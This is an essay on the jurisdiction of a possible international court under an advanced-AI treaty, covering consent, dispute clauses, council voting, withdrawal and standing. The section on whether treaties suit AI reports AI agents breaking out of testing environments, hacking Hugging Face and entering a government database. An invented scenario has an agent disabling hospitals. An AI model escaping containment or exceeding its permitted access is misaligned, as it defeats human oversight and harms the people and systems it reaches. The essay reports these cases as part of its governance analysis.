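# The Jurisdiction of an International Court for Advanced AI

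## What an AI court would be and where matters stand

An AI court would be a standing international court that states create, or give power to, under a treaty on advanced artificial intelligence. As of December 2026, no such court exists, and it would have no treaty to apply, because no international agreement in force limits how capable an AI system may become. The question is therefore what power to settle disputes states could give judges if they agreed on such limits.

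"Advanced AI" here means both artificial general intelligence (AGI), which performs at about human level across a wide range of intellectual tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which substantially exceeds humans at all or nearly all of them. A treaty might license AGI and ban ASI, or cap the computing used to train any model. The choice matters because a court under a treaty can usually decide only what the treaty covers.

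### Consent and jurisdiction

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Some treaties also admit international organisations such as the European Union. To join, a government normally signs the treaty, which shows that it intends to join, and later ratifies it, which makes the promise binding. Most large treaties also need a minimum number of ratifications before they enter into force, and until then the main obligations bind nobody. Afterwards they bind only the states that joined. Companies are usually not parties. Instead, their governments promise to control them and pass national laws to do so.

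International courts also depend on consent. A company sued in a national court cannot opt out, because a legislature gave that court power over everyone in the country, but no legislature has that power over states. In 1923 the League of Nations asked the Permanent Court of International Justice, the first world court, for its opinion on a dispute between Finland and Soviet Russia over Eastern Carelia. Russia, which was not a League member, refused to take part. The judges declined to answer, reasoning that no state has to submit a dispute to settlement without its consent.

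A state can accept a rule without accepting a court's power to judge whether it has broken that rule. In 2004 the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, found that it had no power to hear Serbia and Montenegro's claims against eight NATO members over the 1999 bombing. It added that states remain responsible for unlawful acts whether or not a court can hear the case. A ban on superintelligence could likewise bind every party to it without giving any court the power to hear cases about violations.

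Jurisdiction is a court's legal power to decide a given dispute between given parties. Lawyers divide it by subject, party, period and place. The International Criminal Court in The Hague, for example, tries individuals, not states or companies, for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. It can consider acts from 1 July 2002 onwards, or from a later date for countries that joined later. The acts must normally have taken place in a member state or been committed by a member state's national, unless the UN Security Council refers the situation.

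An AI treaty would need to define carefully the court's jurisdiction over subject matter, parties, time and place. Suppose the treaty forbids training above a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to train a model. If the court could hear only cases about forbidden training, it could not hear a complaint about a smaller model that turned out to be dangerous. The drafters would also have to decide whether the court hears only states, or also companies and the treaty agency, the international body that would inspect, license and report. Timing would be difficult to settle when a company trains a model before the treaty takes effect and releases it afterwards. Place would be harder still, since the developer's offices, its data centre, its customers and the people its model harms may all be in different countries.

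A court with jurisdiction may still find a claim inadmissible, meaning that it should not hear that particular claim now. In the *Interhandel* case of 1959, Switzerland sued the United States over assets the US government had seized from a Swiss company during the Second World War. The International Court of Justice held the claim inadmissible because the company's own lawsuit was still pending in the American courts. A claimant can often fix this kind of defect by finishing the national case and filing again, but it cannot fix a lack of consent, which only the defendant can give.

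A court decides the merits last, meaning what happened, what the law required, and whether the defendant broke it. A ruling that a court lacks jurisdiction is not a finding on the defendant's conduct, though people often read it as a finding of innocence.

### Three classes of dispute and one invented incident

Disputes under a treaty on advanced AI would fall into three classes.

- Breach of a ban: one state alleges that another let a company on its territory train a system that the treaty forbids.
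- Carrying out the treaty: a state turns inspectors away from a data centre, saying that the treaty exempts military sites, and another party reads the exemption more narrowly.
- Compensation for harm: a state whose hospitals lost power because of an AI system asks for the cost of the damage, which it might be able to do even if nobody broke a rule.

A single event can produce all three, as the following invented incident may.

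A developer incorporated in State A trains a model in a data centre in State B. A firm in State C deploys the model as an autonomous agent, software that carries out tasks on its own. The agent disables hospitals and the power supply in State D.

Lawyers would call State A the developer's home state, State B the data centre's host state, and the firm in State C the deployer.

### Where treaty-making stands in December 2026

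The nearest thing to a binding AI treaty is the Council of Europe's framework convention, which is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. The convention opened for signature in September 2024. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, as Wahl notes in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed signatures from the EU and 20 states, including the United States but not China. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May. Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), and the Council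 of Europe's list for November showed no further ratifications up to the 9th. With only two ratifications, one of them from a member state, the convention is not in force.

The convention is not about superintelligence and sets no limit on how capable a system may become. Under it, parties settle disputes through negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice. Each party also has some freedom in how it deals with private companies, which develop most advanced AI. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, and the EU said it would do so through its AI Act.

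In August 2025, the UN General Assembly settled the terms of two new bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue held its first session in July 2026. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, wrote in August that these efforts cannot lead to binding regulation and that the UN was not discussing a treaty. The lack of binding rules is partly intentional. Chatham House had already observed in *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) that the new mechanisms do not aim to enforce one approach on everybody.

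China has gone furthest towards a new organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The agreement is a treaty, but a limited one that creates no court. Magliveras went through it article by article and found two organs, a Council and a Secretariat, and a remit that covers only civilian AI. It takes effect after only three ratifications. With three members the quorum would be two, so two governments could take decisions for the whole organisation.

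At the UN's high-level week in September, speakers raised AI in 128 of 194 statements, up from five four years earlier, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The day before the speeches began, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the office of the President of the Republic of Finland. They asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Convening states falls short of judging disputes between them. The signatories included leaders from Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, which had signed the WAICO agreement two months before, so the two camps overlap more than talk of rival blocs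 suggests.

On 22 September, President Trump told the Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI, and that the Department of Justice would keep watch instead, as Xinhua reported in *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had called the same day for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. On 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting on safety risks from increasingly capable AI systems, where the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned against any drift "toward global governance". Kratsios had also rejected "centralized control and global governance" at the UN a year earlier. The United States was the only country to push back on that occasion, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

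Yet Washington has been willing to deal with Beijing directly. Within days of Trump's speech, the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). Such a channel lets officials talk during an emergency, but it gives nobody the power to rule on who caused it.

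Nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the newest multilateral text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), in Paris on 9 November. The American and Chinese governments did not sign. The declaration recognises a need for legal frameworks that clarify responsibility for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders", as in the invented incident. But it is a political commitment, and it names no court, no procedure and no rule for dividing the cost of the damage.

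### Whether treaties suit AI at all

The case for a treaty starts from the fact that AI systems and their effects cross borders while regulators mostly cannot. Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University, argued in *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) that separate national rules let developers move to the laxest country, put conflicting demands on multinational companies and leave gaps where nobody is in charge. Huang wants a treaty-based organisation with binding standards, compliance monitoring and some means of resolving disputes, which is much more than the WAICO agreement contains.

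Two incidents in 2026 illustrate the cross-border point. The Center on International Cooperation recounted how, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) treat technology executives' warnings as grounds for urgent international legal work.

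In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, is the rational choice for the two leading powers, the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they add that states can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

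A toy calculation, using invented numbers rather than Martin and Kelly's, shows how such an argument depends on whether each government expects its rival to comply. Suppose joint restraint is worth 4 to each country, racing while the other holds back is worth 3, racing side by side 2, and holding back alone 0. Let *p* be one government's estimate of the chance that its rival will comply. Restraint then yields 4*p* on average, and racing yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is the better choice when *p* is above two-thirds. Verification helps because it raises *p*. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, makes a related case that a workable pact needs shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, but not trust.

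If racing alone is worth 5 and nothing else changes, racing wins at every value of *p*, and no amount of inspection helps unless cheating also carries a penalty. The main disagreement is therefore over how much a government thinks it would gain by reaching superintelligence first. Another difficulty, according to Salib (2026) in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, is that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Salib proposes that Washington use "the threat of throttling" to bring about a deal that binds both sides. A court could add to the penalty for cheating, but only for states that had agreed beforehand to accept its judgments.

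Several objections to treaties are political. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, sees the UN's ambitions conflicting with US–China rivalry and with private companies' hold on most AI capabilities. The rivalry is by far the more serious obstacle. States have regulated private airlines and chemical manufacturers under treaties for decades, but a treaty without the United States would leave out the home state of many leading AI developers, and the US government has said no at the UN two years in a row. Chatham House adds that parts of the subject, especially military uses, are already too politicised for multilateral progress.

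Speed is another problem. Huang concedes that the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, took many years to conclude, and that its members' differing interests often produce deadlock. The first point is slightly overstated, since less than three years passed between President Eisenhower's proposal in December 1953 and the statute's adoption in October 1956. The Council of Europe convention is better evidence of slow progress. Its obligations are far lighter than a ban's would be, yet it has received only two ratifications in more than two years. Huang proposes starting with a general framework treaty and adding stricter protocols as states agree on them. That may be realistic, but the hard limits, and any court with power over them, would come last.

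In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, written after the September debate, Aguirre (2026) called on every country to act at once by setting up its own licensing regime, making AI companies liable and excluding unsafe firms from its market. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence. These national measures need no foreign government's consent, and a large market can put real pressure on a developer abroad. But they do not give an injured country a way to take another state to court.

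A treaty does not have to create a court. Under the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, a country that departs from the common standards must notify the International Civil Aviation Organization, and Huang credits that duty, rather than sanctions, with near-universal adoption. The partners in the International Space Station went further and waived most damage claims against one another. States negotiating over AI could choose either arrangement instead of a court.

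## Council or court: how states would accept binding judgment

States could send disputes under an AI treaty to a council of governments or to judges. Council members vote as their governments instruct, can consider trade and alliances as well as the treaty's text, and don't have to explain their votes. Judges have to apply the law and explain their decision, and the losing state then has a legal duty to comply. Courts leave some room for national loyalty. A state that appears before the International Court of Justice (ICJ) may appoint a judge for the case if the court doesn't already have one of its nationals, but that judge has only one vote out of about sixteen and no veto.

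### Complaints under the MIRI draft

One of the most detailed drafts of a ban on superintelligence chooses a council. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would forbid new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

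Under Article XI, any party may raise a concern about how another party is carrying out the agreement. It notifies that government and copies in the Executive Council, which governs the agreement, and the Director-General, who runs its technical body. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to clarify. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for clarification, which Scher and colleagues halved because digital developments spread quickly. They think even five days may prove too long.

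If the answer does not settle the matter, the complaining party may ask the Council to "assist in adjudicating and clarifying the concern" and request a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. The Council can share what it knows, hold closed technical sessions and have the technical body compile documents. If it finds a violation, it may require extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which can range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. Article XI sets no deadline for the Council and lists no compensation, so State D in the invented incident would get nothing for its hospitals.

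The Council starts with two members, the United States and China. Article III requires consensus for all its "proactive" decisions, and Article X separately requires consensus for an inspection. Article III does not require an accused member to step aside.

Suppose that State A is the United States, and State D complains that the US government let a developer exceed the limit. If a finding of violation counts as a proactive decision, the American member can block it by withholding agreement. If it does not count, the article supplies no voting rule, and even a majority vote would require both members to agree. The American member could likewise block the inspection that might have produced the evidence.

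The draft lets any party take Protective Actions on credible evidence, with the Council reviewing them afterwards. China could therefore answer an American veto with sabotage, then use its own veto to stop the Council from finding the sabotage disproportionate. Article I presents dispute resolution as a way to avoid unnecessary Protective Actions, but it would fail in this kind of dispute, where such actions are most dangerous.

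A state without a seat has the opposite problem. If State A is a middle power with no ally on the Council, two foreign governments can order it to surrender hardware, and Article XI gives it no appeal. Those two governments can amend the agreement if they both agree, so they could also change the rule they are applying.

Enlarging the Council would not help while consensus remains the rule. Suppose, for illustration, that each member independently has a one-in-ten chance of wanting to shield the accused. Two members would then agree on a finding 81% of the time, five members 59%, and fifteen members 21%.

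A companion version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* avoids this with majority voting. Its council would have fifteen members, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, with one vote each. The United States or China could lose a vote 14 to 1. Six votes might even be enough, since the quorum is ten and the article does not specify whether a majority means most of the members or most of those present. A lawyer could easily fix that gap, and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the same site, acknowledges that its drafters are "not well-versed in international law".

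Older treaties already limit an accused member's right to vote. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Security Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions or force. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours, and neither the accusing state nor the accused state can vote.

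Before 1995, a government that lost a trade case could block the panel's report by refusing to join the consensus. Since then, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have adopted a report unless the loser appeals or all members, including the winner, agree to drop it. A two-member AI council could not just copy this rule, because each power could then convict the other at will. The WTO's rule is tolerable because independent panellists write the reports, which is already a large step from a council towards a court.

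Scher and colleagues favor the small council because they think that powerful states will join only if the agreement serves their security, and that decisions taken within days might persuade governments to wait for a ruling before they act. They also concede that no agreement can stop a party from doing what it thinks its safety requires. These are good reasons for a fast political body, but not for letting that body decide, without any independent check, whether one of its own two members broke the rules.

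### Dispute clauses in other drafts and treaties

The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) requires parties in dispute only to consult, with a view to negotiation or some other peaceful means "of the parties' choice" (Article XII). A government could attend every meeting, reject every proposed method of settlement and still comply. Article II sends reports of suspected AI development to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. The Council of Europe's AI convention adds only that the conference of its parties can help them reach a friendly settlement.

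Arms control treaties follow a similar pattern. The commentary on MIRI's Article XI, which also appears in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention as "encouraged to refer cases to the International Court of Justice as appropriate". Article XIV of that convention, as reproduced on the legal site Lewik, is stricter and allows referral only "by mutual consent". The convention's executive council may offer its good offices, urge the parties to begin a process of their choosing and recommend a time limit. MIRI's Article XI does not mention the International Court of Justice.

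The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996, which is still not in force, has nearly the same wording. According to an article-by-article analysis on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, nothing in the treaty lets its political organs impose a settlement, and a state may not use the dispute article to delay an inspection. The rule against delay would be a useful safeguard in any AI treaty that has both inspectors and judges.

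Political bodies can still penalize an offender if they vote by majority. In April 2021, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights after investigators attributed chemical attacks to its air force. Neither Syria nor Russia, which opposed the suspension, could veto it.

Some AI proposals briefly mention adjudicators. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a discussion paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) in Canada, lists a political council, a scientific commission, an agency, a joint laboratory and "an adjudication mechanism to settle disputes". This separates judging from politics, which MIRI's draft does not do. The phrase does not specify whether judges would sit on the mechanism, whether its rulings would be binding, or whether a state could refuse to appear.

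*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) outlines an expert agency whose adjudication body could "decide both on suspected human rights violations and on insufficient prevention", and could settle disputes between member states. Lower bodies might refer questions of principle to the adjudication body, much as national courts refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice. The paper also raises the concern that harmful AI systems might come to influence the adjudicators.

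Most of the literature has concentrated on subjects other than dispute settlement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and organises them by thresholds, regulation, type of agreement, scientific consensus, standards, auditing, verification and incentives, with no separate heading for dispute settlement. It describes Tolga Bilge's proposed Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation as creating a commission and a joint laboratory. A panel that reported in 2025 to the council of former UN General Assembly presidents recommended an observatory, a certification system, a framework convention and a study of a UN agency, but not a tribunal.

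Existing courts are better models for a statute. *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (Opinio Juris, 2025) recommends studying the International Criminal Court closely, though it grants that the court's model would not fit AI neatly. Scher and colleagues mention in a footnote that parties might explore extending crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately pursue superintelligence. That would put individuals on trial but would not resolve disputes between states.

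### Routes to a court's jurisdiction

The most useful route for an injured state is a compromissory clause, a treaty article in which the parties agree in advance to send disputes about the treaty to a court or arbitrators. Article IX of the Genocide Convention, for example, lets either side take a dispute to the ICJ on its own. If an AI treaty had such a clause and States A and D had both joined, D could sue A without asking for its consent again.

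Whether the court can hear a case often depends on the wording of these clauses. In 2011 the ICJ dismissed Georgia's claim against Russia under the racial discrimination convention because Georgia had not first tried to negotiate over the matter, as the clause required. A clause also covers only disputes about its own treaty. When Ukraine sued Russia under the Genocide Convention after the 2022 invasion, the court held in 2024 that it could decide whether Ukraine had committed genocide, as Russia alleged, but not whether the invasion was lawful.

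Drafters who fear that a clause will deter governments from joining a treaty can put it in an optional protocol, a separate treaty that states join or leave independently of the main one. The 1963 convention on consular relations has such a protocol, and the United States relied on it, among other treaties, to sue Iran over the embassy hostages in 1979. The 1985 ozone convention builds the option into the treaty itself. Under *Article 11*, published on the UN Environment Programme's website, a state may declare in writing, when it joins or later, that it accepts arbitration or the ICJ as compulsory. Very few of the convention's 198 parties have done so.

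Under the ICJ's statute, a state can make a general declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction over all legal disputes with any other state that has made the same declaration. More than 70 states have such declarations in force. Of the Security Council's five permanent members, only the United Kingdom has one.

States can also wait for a dispute and then submit it jointly by special agreement, as the United States and Canada did in 1981 over their sea boundary in the Gulf of Maine. This suits neighbours who both want an answer, but it would work badly for State D because State A would have to agree after the hospitals had lost power, when it already knew that it might lose the case.

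An advisory opinion, a court's answer to a legal question from an authorised body, needs no defendant. The treaty agency might ask the ICJ whether a limit on training also covers later fine-tuning. The chemical weapons and test ban treaties both allow such requests if the UN General Assembly authorises them. FAS notes that one standing agreement with the UN could save the agency from needing a new resolution each time. Advisory opinions are not normally binding, but a treaty can make them so. Under the 1946 convention on the UN's immunities, the UN and a member state in dispute must accept the ICJ's opinion as decisive. Only states can be parties to cases before the ICJ, so an AI treaty could use the same approach for disputes between a government and the agency.

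### Reservations

A state can make a reservation when it joins a treaty, which excludes or changes the effect of a provision for that state. It may do this unless the treaty forbids it or the reservation would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. In 2006, when the Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Rwanda, the ICJ held that a state can join the Genocide Convention while rejecting Article IX, which lets the court hear disputes under the convention. The American reservation to Article IX requires specific US consent for each case, and in 1999 the court removed Yugoslavia's claim against the United States from its list because the United States had not consented. China does not accept Article IX either.

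States also attach limits to general declarations. The American declaration of 1946 excluded domestic matters "as determined by the United States of America", which let the defendant decide whether the court could hear the case. The opposing state can invoke such a limit too. France had a similar one when it sued Norway over unpaid loans, and in 1957 Norway invoked it and the case ended. If a government excluded AI cases about "national security, as we define it", any state it sued could use the same exclusion against it.

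The simplest remedy is to forbid reservations, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for its main articles, but some governments would then stay out. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea bars most reservations but lets states exclude a short list of disputes, including those about military activities. A similar list in an AI treaty could exempt military data centres and leave disputes over civilian training runs with the court. Governments could then avoid the court by moving a forbidden project to a military data centre.

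### The American and Chinese records

The best-known conflict between a great power and the ICJ began on 9 April 1984, when Nicaragua sued the United States for arming rebels and mining its harbours. Three days earlier, Secretary of State George Shultz had notified the UN that the American declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction no longer covered disputes with Central American states, effective immediately. But the declaration required six months' notice to terminate it, and the judges ruled that the United States was bound by that requirement.

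The United States also argued that Nicaragua had never completed its own acceptance, a 1929 declaration to the ICJ's predecessor. The court found, by 11 votes to 5, that the declaration could still take effect and that decades of conduct supported it. It also found, by 14 votes to 2, a separate basis for jurisdiction in the compromissory clause of a 1956 friendship treaty. Only the American judge voted against jurisdiction altogether.

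In the November 1984 judgment, the judges rejected the United States' argument that an armed conflict belonged with the Security Council. They said that the Council has political functions and the court judicial ones, and that both can deal with the same events. An AI treaty could therefore give urgent measures to a council and legal findings to a court, without making either wait for the other.

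In January 1985 the United States stopped taking part in the case, and that October it ended its general declaration, effective six months later. The court ruled against it on the merits in June 1986. The United States then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance and never paid compensation. Later American exits look similar. The United States left the consular protocol in 2005, after losing cases about foreign prisoners on death row, and in 2018 it announced the end of a treaty with Iran on the day the ICJ ordered the United States to ease some sanctions.

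China has been more consistent. The People's Republic has never accepted the ICJ's general jurisdiction, and in 2006 it excluded disputes over military activities and sea boundaries from compulsory settlement under the law of the sea. When the Philippines began arbitration anyway, China refused to appear, and it rejected the 2016 award against it. China does support new international institutions. In May 2025 it signed a convention with 32 other states to create a mediation body in Hong Kong, which cannot impose an outcome on a party without its consent. In July it became the first major power to formally propose an international AI organisation, as Völkerrechtsblog noted, but the agreement that followed does not create a court.

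Both governments did, however, accept compulsory dispute settlement at the WTO, and each has brought cases there against the other. The United States has since weakened this system, which it helped design, by blocking appointments to the appeal body. That body has lacked a quorum since December 2019, although panels still hear cases.

### Old models and departing states

Treaties normally govern what happens after they take effect. A developer that trained a huge model the year before would not have violated the treaty, but whether the treaty covers what the developer does with the model afterwards depends on its wording.

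Scher and colleagues would allow existing models but restrict further work on them. Article II of their draft treats any new training of a pre-treaty model as "post-training", which it limits to 10²³ FLOP, compared with 10²⁴ for a new model. A developer could therefore use 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train a new model, with approval, but would breach the agreement by using the same amount on an old one. Miotti's draft is much stricter, because it has states prohibit the "possession and use" of systems above its limit, as well as their development. Under that wording, the firm in State C could be running a prohibited system every day, regardless of when State A's developer trained it.

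A time limit on the court's jurisdiction could still defeat the claim. Many states accept a court's jurisdiction only for disputes that arose after a certain date. In 2005 the ICJ declined to hear Liechtenstein's case against Germany over property confiscated in 1945. The lawsuit concerned German court decisions from the 1990s, but the ICJ found that the real source of the dispute lay before the cut-off date. A state defending an old model would argue the same way, so an AI treaty should say plainly whether the court can hear disputes over models that predate the cut-off.

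A state that leaves a treaty is still responsible for earlier breaches, but the court that would have judged them can lose jurisdiction over cases filed after the withdrawal takes effect. In November 2012, Colombia gave notice that it was leaving a regional treaty that let its neighbours sue it at the ICJ, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. Nicaragua sued one day before the year was up, and in 2016 the court ruled that it had filed in time.

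A notice period is therefore also a deadline for suing. This complicates the proposal in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) for a short notice period of four months. Finke imagines a country outside the treaty that has been far behind but obtains enough chips to train at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a party that gave notice when construction started would be free to respond when construction ended. Four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in an earlier study of 86 agreements. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

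Other treaties and drafts vary widely in how much notice a state must give before withdrawing. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, required three months, Miotti's draft requires six, and the Paris climate agreement and the treaty banning nuclear weapons require twelve. Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months, though Finke gives the figure as six. MIRI's draft requires twelve months, during which the departing state must remove its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable.

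Four months' notice could be too short for State D. Investigators might need that long just to establish which model had attacked the power supply, and a secret training run could stay hidden for years. A clause preserving the court's power over earlier acts would solve this without lengthening the notice. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, still decides complaints about Russia's conduct up to 16 September 2022, when Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights.

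A court would have less power to review a state's reason for leaving. In both the MIRI and Miotti drafts, a state may withdraw "if it decides" that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, which leaves the decision mostly to the state. Judges could still check whether it gave proper notice and, under MIRI's version, whether it dismantled its hardware. Even this limited review would improve on what happened after North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Governments still disagree about whether the withdrawal was valid, and no court has had the power to decide.

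### States that stay outside

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main code on how treaties work, a treaty binds only the states that join it. If State B never joined, hosting the training run would not breach the treaty, and State D could not bring State B before the AI court. A ban might eventually become customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally, but that would require widespread state practice, which does not yet exist. Even then, State B would have to accept the court's jurisdiction separately.

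Parties can still put pressure on non-parties. Under MIRI's draft, they would deny non-parties advanced AI chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that signatories need not enforce the ban against non-signatories themselves, but must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so. Refusing to sell chips is usually lawful. Bombing a data centre is different, because an agreement among other states cannot remove a non-party's protection under the UN Charter.

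A government that has not joined a treaty can also accept its obligations voluntarily. Ukraine accepted the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction over events on its territory a decade before it became a member. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, has declared that it considers itself bound by the principles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI. This might work for inspections, but Taiwan could not use a court open only to recognised states, and China would have a seat on the Council supervising the arrangement.

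### Whether great powers would accept a court

Many people would dismiss all this because they believe great powers will never let foreign judges rule on their most important technology. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) finds "no appetite" for an AI body nearly as elaborate as the IAEA, and a government gives up much less by accepting an inspectorate than by accepting a court. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) accept that the political will does not yet exist. The American and Chinese records support the same conclusion.

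States might accept binding judgment more readily if the court had a narrow subject. ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation that works on technology and conflict, argues that current efforts are weak because they address all of AI rather than the few places where one country's system clashes with another's. Rules for counting training operations are a good candidate. MIRI's draft counts them either in 16-bit equivalents or in total, whichever is higher. If two 8-bit operations equal one 16-bit operation, a run of 1.5 × 10²⁴ 8-bit operations is only 0.75 × 10²⁴ in 16-bit equivalents, so the words "whichever is higher" decide whether it was legal. Judges with technical advisers could settle that. But a narrow question can have enormous consequences, and a government close to superintelligence would not care that the case was about arithmetic. A narrow subject probably helps most with routine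 disputes about reporting, counting and costs.

Reciprocity is a stronger argument for middle powers than for the United States and China. A court with jurisdiction over both rivals could rule against either, and each might value an impartial finding against the other. Both accepted such an arrangement at the WTO. Under MIRI's draft, though, each would start with a veto, and would give it up only if it wanted rulings against the other more than it feared rulings against itself. Middle powers have no veto to lose, and a court would offer State D, or any other country that hosts data centres but has no seat on the Council, protection that the draft lacks.

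Optional acceptance would let those countries start without waiting for the great powers. The International Criminal Court has some 120 members, although the United States, China and Russia have stayed out and the United States has imposed sanctions on its judges. States are still designing new bodies of this kind. UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, put its *Draft statute of a standing mechanism* for investment disputes before a working group in January 2026.

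The most powerful states might never opt in to the court's jurisdiction. In 1945, UN members promised to negotiate agreements that would place armed forces at the Security Council's disposal, and *Silicon Sovereigns* points out that they have concluded none. If the United States and China stayed out of an AI court, it could hear disputes among its members, but not a claim that either country had broken the ban.

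The United States and China have both accepted binding international judgment before, so it is too strong to say that they never would again. The United States was subject to the ICJ's general jurisdiction for almost forty years, and China accepted binding trade rulings when it joined the WTO in 2001. Neither precedent involved a technology that both governments regard as decisive for their security, and sceptics are probably right that neither would accept binding judgment on such a technology for now. A more realistic first proposal would be a compromissory clause giving the court jurisdiction over disputes about reporting and counting, with an optional protocol for alleged breaches of the ban and a rule that accused members of the council cannot vote.

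## Who could sue and be sued

A compromissory clause would let states sue one another. Unless the treaty also gave hospitals and companies the capacity to be parties, the hospitals in State D could not sue under the clause, and nobody could use it to sue the companies that trained and ran the agent. Capacity is the ability to appear before a given court, whereas standing is the entitlement to bring a particular claim. For example, a state unaffected by the incident would have capacity before a court for states but might lack standing to sue over it.

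### States before the International Court of Justice

Under Article 34 of the ICJ's statute, only states can be parties to a case. State D could therefore sue States A, B and C, if each had consented, but not the developer or the deployer. The hospitals and their patients could not file a case themselves. The developer could not sue State B for seizing its servers, and the treaty agency could neither sue nor be sued.

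People with a grievance against a foreign state depend on their own government to take up the claim, a practice called diplomatic protection. In 2012, after more than thirteen years of litigation, the ICJ ordered the Democratic Republic of the Congo to pay Guinea $95,000 for detaining and expelling Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a Guinean businessman. The judges intended the money for Diallo, but Guinea had decided whether to sue and what to argue. State D's government could likewise decline to sue because its trade with State A mattered more to it than the hospitals' losses.

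Companies also depend on governments to bring their claims. In the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, Belgium sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders in a Canadian company that the Spanish courts had declared bankrupt. The ICJ held that the claim belonged to Canada, which had stopped pursuing it. If State A stopped pursuing its developer's claim, the shareholders' home countries could not normally sue in its place.

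A court open only to states would also exclude the EU, whose AI Act governs much of what AI companies do in its 27 member states. The Law of the Sea Convention avoids this problem by letting the EU join, and in 2000 the European Community and Chile took a dispute over swordfish to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS).

### Companies and agencies before the Seabed Disputes Chamber

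ITLOS also provides the main exception to the rule that international courts are for states. The International Seabed Authority, created by the same convention, controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. A company may explore there only if it has a contract with the Authority and a member state sponsors it. An AI treaty that licensed large training runs would look much the same, with an agency licensing companies and governments sponsoring them.

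Eleven ITLOS judges sit as the Seabed Disputes Chamber, and Article 187 of the convention lists who may bring which kind of case before the chamber. The left column below summarizes the list in ITLOS's *Contentious Proceedings Before the Seabed Disputes Chamber*, and the right column gives invented AI equivalents.

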